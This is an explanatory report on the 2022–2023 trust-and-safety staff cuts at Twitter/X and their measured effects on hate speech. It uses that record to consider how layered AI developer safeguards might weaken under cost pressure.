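# Trust-and-safety cuts at social media platforms, and what they predict for AI safeguards

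## How platforms moderated content before the cuts

Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for the staff and systems that write, apply and review an online service's rules against abuse. Companies have used the phrase since at least 1999, and eBay was an early adopter, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 people who do this work. From late 2022, Twitter (now X), Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and other platforms cut their trust and safety teams, and several also loosened their rules and automated enforcement. Critics expected more abuse. The companies replied that they had been wrongly removing too many posts and that better automation could do more of the moderation.

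AI developers have built their own safety teams and safeguards under similar pressure to limit costs and move quickly, so the platforms' record may help predict how those safeguards will fare. The baseline for that record is October 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter.

### One post, from rule to appeal

In October 2022, Twitter relied first on written policy to decide what to do about a user who replied to a stranger with a string of insults. Its public rules banned targeted harassment, according to its *Annual Compliance Report* (2022), filed under a New Zealand online safety code. Twitter also had hundreds of internal guidelines. Yoel Roth, a former head of trust and safety at Twitter, described one of them in *Content Moderation's Legalism Problem* (2023). Under the "three-insult rule", Twitter stepped in only once a user had posted several mild insults. After the model Chrissy Teigen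 called President Trump a three-word obscenity in 2019, the White House asked Twitter to take the post down, and staff had to decide whether the phrase contained three insults or one insult with two modifiers. Roth counted one. The post stayed up, partly because of that count and partly because Twitter had long tolerated rough criticism of public figures.

Even if the reply to the stranger breaks the rule because it contains three separate insults, Twitter still has to find it. Platforms found many of these posts with classifiers, which are models that score how likely a post is to break a rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how the company built its classifiers. AI teams made general models that could recognise what was in a photo or parse a sentence. "Integrity" teams, Meta's name for the staff who scale up detection and enforcement, turned those into narrower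 models that predicted whether a post was, for instance, hate speech. Separate software then acted on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to a human reviewer.

The enforcement threshold is the score at which a platform takes one of those actions, and people choose it. In an invented example, a platform might delete a post automatically at a score of 0.97, show it to fewer people from 0.80 and queue it for a reviewer from 0.60. Showing a post to fewer people without deleting it is called visibility filtering. Twitter did this by pushing abusive replies down the thread and keeping them out of top search results and recommendations. Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, explained in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the company set a high bar for automatic deletion because a lower one would also delete posts by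 people describing or condemning the abuse they had suffered.

Sarah Roberts, a scholar of content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Marketplace's *Under Elon Musk's leadership, Twitter faces content moderation challenges* (2022) that automation works best on material someone has already flagged, such as known images of child sexual abuse, which software can recognise and remove before it circulates. Twitter suspended 596,997 accounts for child sexual exploitation in the second half of 2021 and found 91% of them through its own tools and through databases of digital fingerprints that companies share. A new insult in a reply has no fingerprint to match, and its meaning depends on who is speaking to whom.

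Our reply has a middling score, so it goes to a person. Meta (2024) says it ranks its queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Blackwell writes that a typical contract moderator reviews hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, and works from memorised policies that change often. These conditions lead to mistakes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, according to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020).

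If the classifier scores the reply too low for any action, the stranger can still report it. Twitter had rebuilt its reporting form that year to ask users what had happened before asking which rule applied, and in its tests the number of reports it could act on rose by 50%. A reviewer who upholds the report can make the author delete the reply and spend a period in read-only mode, and repeated violations can lead to permanent suspension. The author can appeal. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) explains that the company could also refer the hardest cases to the Oversight Board, an outside panel whose decisions on them were binding.

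Outside experts advised Twitter through its Trust and Safety Council, formed in 2016, which brought together around 100 civil rights, child protection and other groups. WHYY's *Musk's Twitter disbands its Trust and Safety advisory group* notes that the council had no decision-making power and did not review individual disputes. But Twitter consulted it on thirteen projects in 2021, and after members worried that an automatic blocking feature would let powerful people shut out their critics, the company made each block expire after seven days.

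### Who did the work

The people who wrote the rules were a tiny part of the workforce. In an interview published by Poynter (2023), Roth said the rest were product managers, engineers, designers, researchers, operations staff and the contractors who did the front-line reviewing. Counts of Twitter's trust and safety staff therefore ranged from about 200 to several thousand, depending on who was included. Roberts told Fortune (2022) that almost all of Twitter's moderators were contractors. Facebook and YouTube relied on outside firms too. Barrett put the number of moderators in 2020 at 15,000 for Facebook and Instagram, 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products, and 1,500 for Twitter. Outsourcing saved money and let companies add or cut reviewers quickly.

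Automated moderation also needed engineers to maintain it, because classifiers become less accurate as users invent new slurs, spell old ones differently and argue about events that were not in the training data. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of automated comment moderation, found that an abuse classifier's performance can fall significantly in as little as four months, and faster when the topic of conversation shifts abruptly, as it did with COVID-19. Almost every remedy requires people to label some of the new material. At Meta, reviewers' decisions supplied those labels. Melissa Ingle, a contract data scientist who helped write and monitor Twitter's models for political misinformation, expected the models to get steadily worse at catching abuse without staff to maintain them, according to The Advocate's *Fired Transgender Twitter Employee Speaks Out About Content Moderation*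 (2022). Ingle had just lost that job, but the prediction is consistent with the research.

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent moderators home and briefly relied more on software, with far fewer reviewers. All three warned that the software would remove too much. Barrett cites a Facebook system, tuned to stop profiteering, that flagged posts by volunteers sewing masks for nurses. This is an anecdote, and the episode was not an experiment, but it shows that losing reviewers can lead to wrongful removals as well as missed abuse.

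### The build-up after 2016

Moderation on this scale was fairly new. In 2009 Facebook's moderation team had 12 people and a single page of rules. Dave Willner, who was on the team, told Barrett that the rules amounted to deleting "things like Hitler and naked people". Facebook had about 1,000 moderators for more than a billion users by 2013, and 4,500 moderators by 2016. After further expansion, it had one moderator for every 160,000 users in 2020.

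Several shocks drove the later hiring. A former Twitter executive said in YourValley's *Insider Q&A* that the company grasped what unmoderated accounts could do to a democracy when Russia interfered in the 2016 US presidential election. In 2017, after users posted videos of killings to Facebook, including one that stayed up for about 24 hours, Zuckerberg promised 3,000 more moderators. Advertisers had also put pressure on Facebook in 2013, when some large companies threatened to leave over pages that joked about rape. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) reports that the company's wider safety and security workforce grew from 10,000 in 2016 to 40,000 five years later, and that it spent more than $13 billion on safety and security over that period. The 40,000 included outside moderators, according to Arise TV's *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And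 Security Since 2016*.

Twitter never had that much money, but it also bought more automation. A Twitter representative told Canada's parliament that technology now flagged 38% of the accounts that came up for review, up from none (openparliament.ca). By 2022, trust and safety had a professional association, an academic journal and its first global conference for practitioners. *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025) places this high point just before the layoffs.

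Even before the cuts, few outsiders thought the system was good. Barrett called the staffing grossly inadequate and wanted the number of moderators doubled, with particular attention to countries such as Myanmar and Ethiopia, where Facebook had expanded without enough reviewers who knew the languages. Others complained of censorship. The system was already missing a good deal of abuse and removing some posts it should have left alone.

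### Three ways to keep score

Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that showed material that breaks the platform's current rules. Facebook (2019) compared it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Staff sample views and label what was on the screen. If 5 of 10,000 sampled views showed hate speech, its prevalence is 0.05%, the figure Rosen gave for Facebook in 2021. Because the measure counts views, one viral post can affect it more than a thousand posts that nobody saw. Prevalence also depends on the current rules, so a company that starts permitting a certain insult lowers the figure even if what people post doesn't change.

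Proactive detection means using software to find violations before any user reports them. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and its software found 970 of them first, the proactive rate is 97%. The rate would still be 97% if another 9,000 violating posts had stayed up, because it covers only posts the platform removed. Facebook's rate for hate speech was 23.6% when the company began reporting it and over 97% in 2021. Rosen acknowledged that the rate leaves out violations the platform misses when he argued that prevalence was the better measure.

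Enforcement precision is the share of removals that were correct under the platform's rules. If reviewers re-examine 1,000 removed posts and find 985 broke a rule, precision is 98.5%. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this method, in which two people may label the same item and a third settles disagreements. Twitter made users remove about 6.6 million pieces of content in the first half of 2022, so each percentage point of precision lost would have meant about 66,000 more wrongful removals.

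Raising the threshold for automatic deletion should improve precision, since the software then acts only on the clearest cases, but it also leaves more abuse on the site for people to see. A company can therefore be right to report fewer mistakes even when its critics are right to report more abuse.

### The safeguards of an AI developer

AI developers also rely on safeguard layers, which are separate barriers against the same harm. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the first barrier is refusal training, which should make the model decline. An input classifier also scores the prompt and an output classifier scores the answer, and either can stop the exchange if the user's wording gets around the training. Account enforcement lets the developer suspend a user who keeps trying. Before the model is released, staff and outside testers run pre-release tests of what it can do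 and how easily its safeguards fail. The developer's frontier safety framework is a published policy that sets out which safeguards are required at each level of dangerous capability.

Some AI safeguards closely resemble platform moderation. Both use classifiers that score text against a rule, with a threshold that someone has to set, and account enforcement is also much the same. Pre-release tests resemble the "Integrity Review" that Facebook required of new products by 2021. Refusal training is harder to match, because a platform cannot train its users. Twitter's closest equivalent was a prompt asking people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it. In a controlled trial, people who saw the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets. A more important difference is that a frontier safety framework binds the company that wrote it, and the company can change it, whereas Twitter's rules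 bound users, whom Twitter could punish.

Engineers call this stacking of barriers defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for it because no single safety technique is reliable enough alone. The gain from each added layer depends on the layers failing independently, a condition that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also stresses. A common cause, meaning a single event or pressure that weakens several layers at once, can be technical. For example, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes software that one kind of AI model writes, defends and tests, so a flaw that this kind of model misses gets past all three stages.

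Layers of moderation can also fail together because they share a boss or a budget. Twitter's policy writers, engineers and reviewers did different jobs, but one company paid them all. A single round of cuts could remove the reviewers, the labels they produced for the classifiers, the engineers who would have retrained the classifiers, and the staff who answered appeals. An owner could get a similar result by changing the rule that every layer enforced, without dismissing anyone. User reports came from outside the company, but the company still had to pay someone to read them.

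## What Twitter cut between October 2022 and May 2023

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter at the end of October 2022 and dismissed its board and top executives. The company then had about 7,500 employees. Roughly 5,000 had left by early January, Wagner reported in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (2023). Published figures for losses of trust and safety staff range from 15% to 80% because they cover different workers and dates. The fullest figures are those the company had to give Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which published them in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

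### Two rounds of layoffs

On 28 October, Musk tweeted that Twitter would form a content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" and would not make major content decisions or reinstate accounts until the council had met. On 4 November, he laid off about half of the company's staff.

Yoel Roth, who still ran trust and safety, tried to reassure advertisers and civil rights groups. He tweeted that the layoffs had affected about 15% of his organisation, compared with about 50% of the company, and that front-line moderators were the least affected. But much of Twitter's safety work happened outside Roth's organisation. Engadget's *Twitter's Head of Safety says election integrity is 'top priority'* (2022) notes that Twitter had closed its whole curation team, which countered misinformation, and had cut policy and communications staff and many of its safety engineers.

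Twitter cut about 4,400 of its roughly 5,500 contractors over the weekend of Saturday 12 November, according to *Elon only trusts Elon*, a report by Platformer, a technology newsletter with sources inside the company. Twitter warned neither the contractors nor their managers, and some contractors found out when they could no longer log in. One manager complained on the company's internal chat that a contractor had lost access "in the middle of making critical changes to our child safety workflows". Roth resigned at about this time, and Ella Irwin, who had joined Twitter in June, took over. Musk also gave the remaining staff an ultimatum to work long hours, and hundreds more left.

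Twitter made smaller cuts on Friday 6 January 2023. At least a dozen people in Dublin and Singapore lost their jobs, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region. Wagner's sources said Twitter had also cut workers who handled misinformation policy, global appeals and state media. Irwin confirmed that several people had lost their jobs but disputed parts of this list. She said Twitter had added staff to its appeals department and had dropped roles in areas without enough "volume" to justify them. TechCentral reported that Irwin resigned a few months later, becoming the second head of trust and safety to leave under Musk.

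### The paid-verification launch

Between the two November layoffs, Musk opened Twitter's "verified" badge to anyone who paid $8 a month for its subscription service, Twitter Blue. Until then the badge had marked high-profile accounts that Twitter had vetted.

The trust and safety team had circulated a seven-page list of recommendations, a copy of which Platformer obtained, on 1 November, eight days before the launch. The team gave its highest risk rating to the predictions that scammers would buy the badge whenever they stood to gain more than it cost, and that people would impersonate world leaders, advertisers and election officials. Musk was then considering a price of $99 a year, but he chose a lower monthly price, which made pranks cheaper.

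The team also explained how much of Twitter's moderation depended on the old badge. Staff used it as evidence when they enforced the rule against impersonation. Twitter also gave badge holders extra protection against wrongful enforcement because it assumed it knew who they were. Selling the badge would make it useless for both purposes. Twitter also had no automated way to remove badges from existing accounts, and about 400,000 verified users might decline to pay.

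The team won a few concessions, including a separate "official" badge for some prominent accounts. But according to Platformer's sources, Esther Crawford, the product director who was shown the list, declined to adopt anything that would delay the launch. The sources said Musk had also heard the warnings. Blue went on sale on 9 November, and impostors were soon posing as officials and companies. A fake account for the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free, and Twitter took six hours to remove the tweet. By the evening after the launch, Twitter had stopped taking new Blue subscribers.

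The safety team had enough staff to forecast the trouble accurately, and the people in charge had the forecast, so understaffing can't explain the decision to launch. The team had no power to hold the product back.

### The amnesty

In late November Musk asked Twitter's users whether he should grant a "general amnesty" to suspended accounts that had not broken the law or "engaged in egregious spam". About 72% of voters said yes. He had already reinstated several accounts, including former President Donald Trump's and the psychologist Jordan Peterson's. Banares (2022) reported that Musk did not keep his promise to wait for a moderation council, and that he accused activist groups of breaking a deal over it.

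Platformer's *Why some tech CEOs are rooting for Musk*, as quoted by BGR, reported that Twitter's amnesty had begun with the reinstatement of about 62,000 accounts with more than 10,000 followers each, including 75 with over a million. X told eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts by the end of May 2023, which the regulator took to mean accounts in Australia. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* treats 62,000 as the worldwide total, but the real total was probably higher because Platformer's figure left out smaller accounts.

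Twitter had originally suspended 194 of the 6,103 reinstated Australian accounts, or about 3%, for hateful conduct. In Australia at least, most of the reinstated accounts had therefore broken some other rule. A small number of accounts can still reach many people if they have large followings. X said it had carried out a risk assessment on every reinstated account and had put none under additional scrutiny, such as suspending them again after fewer violations than usual. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, called the combination of fewer safety staff and thousands of returning rule-breakers "a bit of a perfect storm".

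In December Twitter also disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a panel of outside experts that gave the company advice and early warnings but had no veto. One former member told Fortune that the platform was no longer safe (Botros, *'The platform isn't safe anymore'*, 2022). X later confirmed to the regulator that it had not replaced the council with any other body of outside experts.

### From removing posts to hiding them

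Twitter also changed the penalty for breaking a rule. On 30 November 2022, it said it would rely more heavily on visibility filtering, which reduces the reach of violating posts, and summed up the policy as "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach". Twitter gave the details in April 2023 in *Freedom of speech, not reach*. It would put a public label on tweets that might break its rule against hateful conduct, make them harder to find and keep advertisements away from them. It would still remove illegal content and suspend "bad actors". Users could object to a label on their tweets, but at first they had no guarantee of a reply. The labels went live on 24 April, according to Engadget's *Twitter starts putting labels on tweets with restricted reach* (2023).

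Twitter had long used visibility filtering against misinformation and had written it into its hateful conduct policy before Musk bought the company, as Paul and Dang reported in *Twitter exec says moving fast on moderation, as harmful content surges* (2022). Former employees told them that Twitter had been preparing some of the changes since the previous year. Musk had attacked the old management for visibility filtering. He gave chosen journalists internal records of executives discussing it and accused the company of "shadowbanning", or hiding people's posts without telling them, according to Fortune (2023). The public label addressed the secrecy, which was the most reasonable part of his complaint.

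X told eSafety that by July 2023 it had labelled more than 700,000 posts, and that these got 81% less reach than a "healthy" post. More than a third of users deleted their post once they learned of the restriction, and about 4% appealed. The 81% figure compares hateful posts with ordinary ones, and hateful posts might have reached fewer people anyway, so the label may account for only part of the gap. Even with reduced reach, the person a post insults may well still see it.

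### Musk's reasons

Musk first justified the November layoffs on financial grounds, tweeting that day that there was "no choice" when Twitter was losing over $4 million a day. He had financed the purchase partly with almost $13 billion of debt, on which Wagner put the interest at around $1.5 billion a year, or about $4.1 million a day. Musk gave no breakdown of the loss, but this interest may have been a large part of it. Revenue was also falling, reportedly by 35% in the fourth quarter of 2022 (Fortune, 2023). Musk blamed activists for frightening advertisers away, but some advertisers were worried about the safety cuts.

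Although financial trouble is a good explanation for company-wide layoffs, it poorly explains the amnesty, which brought no obvious savings and risked putting off more advertisers. Musk justified the amnesty by appealing to free speech. He released selected company documents, the "Twitter Files", to argue that the previous management had suppressed right-wing voices. But he applied the principle unevenly. In December Twitter suspended several journalists, one of whom said he had criticised Musk but broken none of the listed policies. Fortune (2022) reported that Bari Weiss, a columnist who had published some of the Twitter Files, called for the journalists' return, and Musk reinstated them.

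Irwin made a more practical argument to Reuters in December. She said Twitter had relied too much on slow, labour-intensive human review, and that Musk wanted more automation and a team willing to take risks. Her best example was child safety, where Twitter now automatically took down tweets reported by people with a record of accurate reports. It had discussed this idea before the purchase but delayed it. Twitter also restricted search terms and hashtags that abusers favoured, even if they also had innocent uses. Carolina Christofoletti, who researches child abuse material, told Reuters that some posts had disappeared as little as 30 seconds after she reported them.

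This is evidence for the company's side, though it covers one kind of abuse and comes partly from the executive responsible. It is also hard to reconcile with the free-speech argument, because on child safety Twitter was choosing to restrict more and accept more mistakes.

### The staffing table

eSafety sent its legal notice in June 2023, a month before Twitter became X. The company's answers gave worldwide headcounts for the day before the acquisition and for a date seven months later.

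| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers focused on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

These figures deserve more weight than tweets and leaks, because X knew its own workforce and had a legal duty to answer. But eSafety found that several of the answers X gave by the deadline were incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant, and X had to supply more information afterwards. The table also compares staffing on only two days, so if Twitter cut a team heavily in November and partly rebuilt it by May, the table would show only the net loss.

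The rows can't be added together either, because the trust and safety total may already include the moderators. If the 4,062 trust and safety staff included all of them, the remaining staff fell from 1,342 to 493, a cut of 63%, which is much worse than the 30% in the table. But X may not have defined the group consistently. For the Asia-Pacific region, it reported 111 trust and safety staff, including contractors, and 2,053 moderators, so the 111 can't have included the moderators.

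### Why other counts differed

Roth's 15% is compatible with X's 30% because he was describing one day's layoffs in one organisation. The contractor cuts, the resignations and the January round came later, and many of the engineers who built safety tools did not report to him. His number was probably right, but it was a poor guide to how much of Twitter's capacity to deal with abuse would remain after the winter.

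The report of 4,400 lost contractors is harder to reconcile with the table. If 5,500 was the total, only about 1,100 contractors of any kind remained after 12 November, yet X counted 2,305 contract moderators the following May. Platformer's figure covered recruiting, advertising sales, marketing and real estate as well as moderation. Sarah Roberts, the UCLA scholar, said of her own estimate of more than 3,000 contractors cut, "All contractors are not content moderation agents" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts*, 2022). But even if all of the roughly 1,100 remaining contractors were moderators, they would be less than half the number X counted in May.

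The 5,500 probably left out many of the front-line moderators who worked for outside firms. Roth had said in early November that more than 2,000 people were doing front-line review, and Musk said in January that "several thousand contractors" were still working on trust and safety. Both statements fit X's table. Twitter may instead have hired moderators again during the winter, and Irwin did say that it had filled some vacancies, but it would have needed to add at least 1,200 while Musk was warning of bankruptcy. The contractor cuts were severe, but it would be wrong to conclude that Twitter had dismissed 80% of its moderators.

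Musk made his January remark in reply to a CNBC report that the trust and safety team was down to fewer than 20 full-time employees. He said there were "hundreds", according to Nair (2023), in *Twitter's headcount reduced to 1,300 employees, report says*. Again, they were probably counting different groups. The team in CNBC's *Twitter is down to fewer than 550 full-time engineers* (2023) made policy recommendations, while Musk was counting everyone whose job touched on safety. They also disagreed about the size of the whole company, which CNBC put at about 1,300 working employees and Musk at about 2,300.

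### Which layers weakened

Engineering lost the most. In December, two people familiar with the cuts told Reuters that more than half of the engineers in Twitter's trust-and-safety unit, called "Health", had gone. Irwin denied that layoffs had seriously affected the unit. X later put the loss of engineers at 80%, which suggests that her critics were closer to the truth, unless most of the engineers left after she spoke.

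The new strategy also depended most on this layer. Twitter said in November that automated detection was playing "an increasingly important role", but over the same seven months it lost four out of five of the engineers who worked on safety. The plan could work for a while, because a classifier keeps scoring posts after its builders leave. Musk might also have been right that the old company employed more engineers than it needed. But an abuse classifier can get worse within months if nobody retrains it. Cutting the engineers saved money immediately, before any loss of accuracy would have appeared.

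The number of contract moderators, who did most of the human review, fell by only 12%, and it barely changed in the Asia-Pacific region, where about three quarters of them worked. Outside that region, the number of contract moderators fell 27%, from 599 to 437, and the number of moderators Twitter employed directly fell from 68 to 24. Some moderators in Asia-Pacific may have handled posts from other regions, so these figures don't show which users lost protection.

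Twitter lost most of its links with outside organisations. It closed its Trust and Safety Council and cut its public policy staff by 78%. In Australia, it went from three public policy staff and one trust and safety worker to nobody in either role by May 2023. X acknowledged that it had no formal engagement with any First Nations organisation between losing its Australian staff and the end of that month, though it said it had worked with many in earlier years.

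Twitter lacked some safeguards even before Musk bought it. It had no full-time staff who worked only on hateful conduct, before or after the purchase. X said that a broader team handled it along with other kinds of "toxicity". Twitter also used no automated tools to look for hateful conduct in direct messages. Over the 16 months covered by eSafety's questions, it identified just 18 hateful direct messages, all through user reports. Because Twitter had no other way of finding these messages, its slower handling of reports after the purchase mattered more than it would have for public tweets.

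X also told eSafety that it had no system for prioritizing expert reports of hateful conduct, no tool designed to detect "pile-ons", in which many accounts attack one person, and no tests of whether its recommendation software was amplifying hate. It said it did not block links to websites dedicated to harmful content. eSafety dates some of these answers to May 2023, so we can't conclude that every gap existed under the previous management. Still, the answers make it harder to blame all of Twitter's weaknesses on the layoffs.

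On 30 November 2022, Twitter told users that "none of our policies have changed" and that the safety team was "strong and well-resourced". The first claim was wrong, because Twitter had stopped enforcing its policy on misleading COVID-19 information a week earlier, as a user pointed out in a correction preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2022).

The claim is better supported on hateful conduct. In April 2023 the written policy still banned attacks on people for their race, religion, disability and other protected characteristics, and still allowed the company to remove posts and suspend accounts. X also said paying subscribers had to follow the same rules as everyone else. By the end of May it had 55 safety engineers and 2,356 moderators to enforce those rules.

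## What was measured on X after the cuts

Researchers have measured hate speech on X more closely than any other harm there, and the main independent counts all rose after Elon Musk bought the company. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the cuts, because the purchase, the first layoffs, a US midterm election and the amnesty for suspended accounts all fell within about a month. Researchers also soon lost most of their access to the data.

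### The first weeks

Within two weeks, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a count showing that people were using one anti-Black slur at three times the 2022 average (Klepper, 2022, *Anti-Black racial slur on Twitter was 3x higher than the 2022 average*). Twitter's safety chief attributed the surge to a "focused, short-term trolling campaign" (quoted in Miller, 2023). Researchers at Tufts University, who had a feed of every public tweet, also found that hate speech had become more visible (Digital Planet, *Here’s Proof Hate Speech Is More Viral on Elon Musk’s Twitter*).

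Some of the earliest academic evidence is in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), which followed users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. Hate speech quadrupled as a share of their tweets immediately after Musk bought the company. It then fell, though its peaks still tended to be higher than any in the month before the purchase.

Slurs are easy to search for, but people also type them to quote, condemn or reclaim them. Social Media Today traced one dispute to this problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted every English-language mention of a slur, including retweets, and found that slurs against Black and transgender people were up by about 60% in December. Sprinklr, a company working for Twitter, instead used a model that scored how toxic each tweet was.

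The early studies also covered short periods. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024), for example, tracked 32 ethnic slurs from one month before the purchase to one month after, and could not establish a cause. Two months of data is too little to distinguish a burst of trolling from a lasting change.

### Seventeen months of slurs

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, ran a much longer count, from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. They sampled five random five-minute windows a day and collected English-language posts containing at least one term from a list of terms common in hate speech. They scored these posts with Perspective, a Google classifier, and kept those that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity. They also required a score of no more than 0.3 for sexual explicitness, because many pornographic posts use the same words without attacking anyone. To check the filter,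 they read 100 posts from before it was applied and 100 that passed it. People used slurs in a clearly harmful way in 44 of the first group and 91 of the second.

The team estimated that users posted 2,179 hate posts a week before the purchase and 3,246 a week after it, an increase of about 50%. To check whether posting had increased overall, the team also collected posts containing the words "thing", "any" or "tell". These rose by 8%. Relative to these ordinary posts, hate posts increased by about 38%.

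The largest spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement featuring Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Leaving out that week reduces the increase to 44%. The increase also remained when the team excluded reposts, and when it used Perspective's score for attacks on identity groups instead of its toxicity score.

The weekly totals are less exact than they look, because the team sampled 25 minutes a day and scaled up the result. The sample contains only about 3,000 hate posts, or roughly 38 a week before the purchase and 56 after. Over 17 months, that is enough to establish that hate posts increased, but the figures for particular kinds of hate are less certain. Homophobic posts rose by about a third and racist posts by 42%. Transphobic posts rose by 260%, but in the sample this was a change from about two posts a week to about seven.

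Hate posts also received 70% more likes a week in total. The growth in likes on ordinary posts is unclear, because the paper gives it as 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly totals imply 32%. Likes per post are a safer comparison. The average hate post went from 2.4 likes to 2.7, and the average ordinary post from 9.3 to 10.0. Most of the extra likes on hate posts therefore came from the increase in the number of those posts.

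### Antisemitic posts

*Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk’s Acquisition* (Miller, Weir and colleagues, 2023) combined more than 20 machine-learning models to find English-language tweets that were plausibly antisemitic, rather than relying on slurs. The researchers worked for CASM Technology and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank. The weekly average of such tweets rose from 6,204 before the purchase to 12,762 after it. It was still high in February 2023, by which time a short trolling campaign should have faded.

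The researchers also counted 3,855 accounts that were created in the eleven days from 27 October and went on to post at least one antisemitic tweet, more than three times the earlier rate. This suggests that some people joined or returned because they expected a friendlier reception.

ISD's *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk* (2023) found that about 12% of the antisemitic tweets posted after the purchase later became unavailable, compared with 6% of those posted before. Twitter may have been removing a larger share, though users may have deleted some of the tweets themselves. On these figures, the number of antisemitic tweets that became unavailable roughly quadrupled, from about 370 to about 1,530 a week, but the number that stayed up still nearly doubled, from about 5,800 to about 11,200.

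Part of the rise may have been caused by events outside Twitter. The rapper Kanye West made a series of antisemitic remarks that autumn, and ISD found many tweets supporting such comments. The 106% increase is also in the number of antisemitic tweets, and isn't adjusted for any growth in tweeting overall.

### How much hate Twitter removed before

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found that Twitter was removing very little hate speech before the purchase. Losing moderators and engineers may therefore have made less difference than if it had been removing most of it. They started with all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, about five weeks before the purchase. Native speakers of eight languages labelled a representative sample of 540,000 tweets, using Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct.

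On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 original tweets a day. Hickey and colleagues estimated only 2,179 a week for English before the purchase. Their slur count is therefore useful for tracking whether hate speech was rising or falling, but it leaves out nearly all hateful tweets.

Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Tweets containing explicit violence were no more likely to have disappeared than other hateful tweets, and several that openly called for mass violence against protected groups were still up. Twitter was far better at removing other kinds of content. After adjusting for differences between tweets and their authors, Tonneau and colleagues found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points more likely, while hateful tweets were about as likely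 to disappear as neutral ones.

Musk took over during those five months, so his cuts might have caused some of the failure. The researchers mainly blame the previous team, which was still in place for roughly the first month and did not promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. Excluding accounts that Musk later reinstated did not change the results.

This makes it unlikely that weaker removal alone caused the increases in the other studies. If Twitter had stopped removing hateful tweets altogether, the number left up would have risen from 80 in every 100 to 100, an increase of 25%. Hickey and colleagues found an increase of about 50%, and ISD found 106%. The calculation is rough, because Twitter may have removed slurs more often than other hate speech, and suspending someone also prevents their future posts. But most of the increase probably came from people posting more hate.

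### Why people posted more

Hickey and colleagues decline to name a cause for the rise in hate speech. They found that it had started just before Musk took over, so the layoffs can't have started it. Users may have expected looser moderation because Musk had promised it. The midterm election and Twitter's decision to reinstate influential accounts it had suspended for hate probably contributed too. In April 2023 Twitter also deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy, which may have helped transphobic posts stay up.

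Several of these explanations involve Musk's other decisions rather than the staff cuts. A new owner who announces that he will moderate less and lets suspended users return could encourage abuse even if he keeps every moderator. The staffing figures can't separate these effects, because Musk cut staff and made the other changes at nearly the same time.

Hickey and colleagues did not compare Twitter with another platform. If the same slurs had also become more common on Reddit that winter, an election or a general change in online behaviour might explain much of the rise. The company's decisions would be a better explanation if the slurs had become more common only on Twitter. According to Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, the most convincing studies of moderation are experiments or compare affected users with a group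 that the change did not affect.

The better-designed studies that Ofcom reviews suggest that suspensions and bans reduce toxic speech among the users who remain. When Twitter suspended Donald Trump, the toxicity of his followers' tweets fell by around 25% compared with those of a representative sample of US users. After Reddit banned some communities, members who stayed on the site cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. It is reasonable to expect a mass amnesty to have the opposite effect, though neither study tested one.

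Ofcom also tested Perspective, the classifier that Hickey and colleagues used, on a set of social media comments that people had labelled. Perspective missed most of the hate speech, and its accuracy varied with the ethnic group under attack. Hickey's team had checked that the posts in their count were mostly hateful, but that check provides little information about the hate speech Perspective missed. If Perspective missed the same proportion every month, the trend would still be right. But if users switched from coded insults to open slurs once they thought they could get away with it, the count would exaggerate the increase.

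### What happened to users' reports

X's operating data are a more direct measure of the staff cuts' effects than any count of posts, because someone has to deal with each report. X told eSafety that its median response time to reports of hateful posts rose from 10 hours before the purchase to 12 hours after it. For direct messages, where X depended entirely on user reports, the median rose from 16 hours to 28.

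These delays are consistent with X having fewer people to review reports, though a surge in reports could also have caused them. The delays matter because reports can get hateful posts deleted. In an experiment on Twitter that Ofcom describes, reporting a hateful tweet made Twitter 66% more likely to delete it, but did not make the tweet's author any less hateful afterwards.

The share of Australian reports that X upheld also fell, from 0.86% to 0.75%. Twitter had already rejected over 99% of these reports under its old management. The fall may mean that reviewers became more lenient or less careful, or that users sent in more reports about posts that broke no rule.

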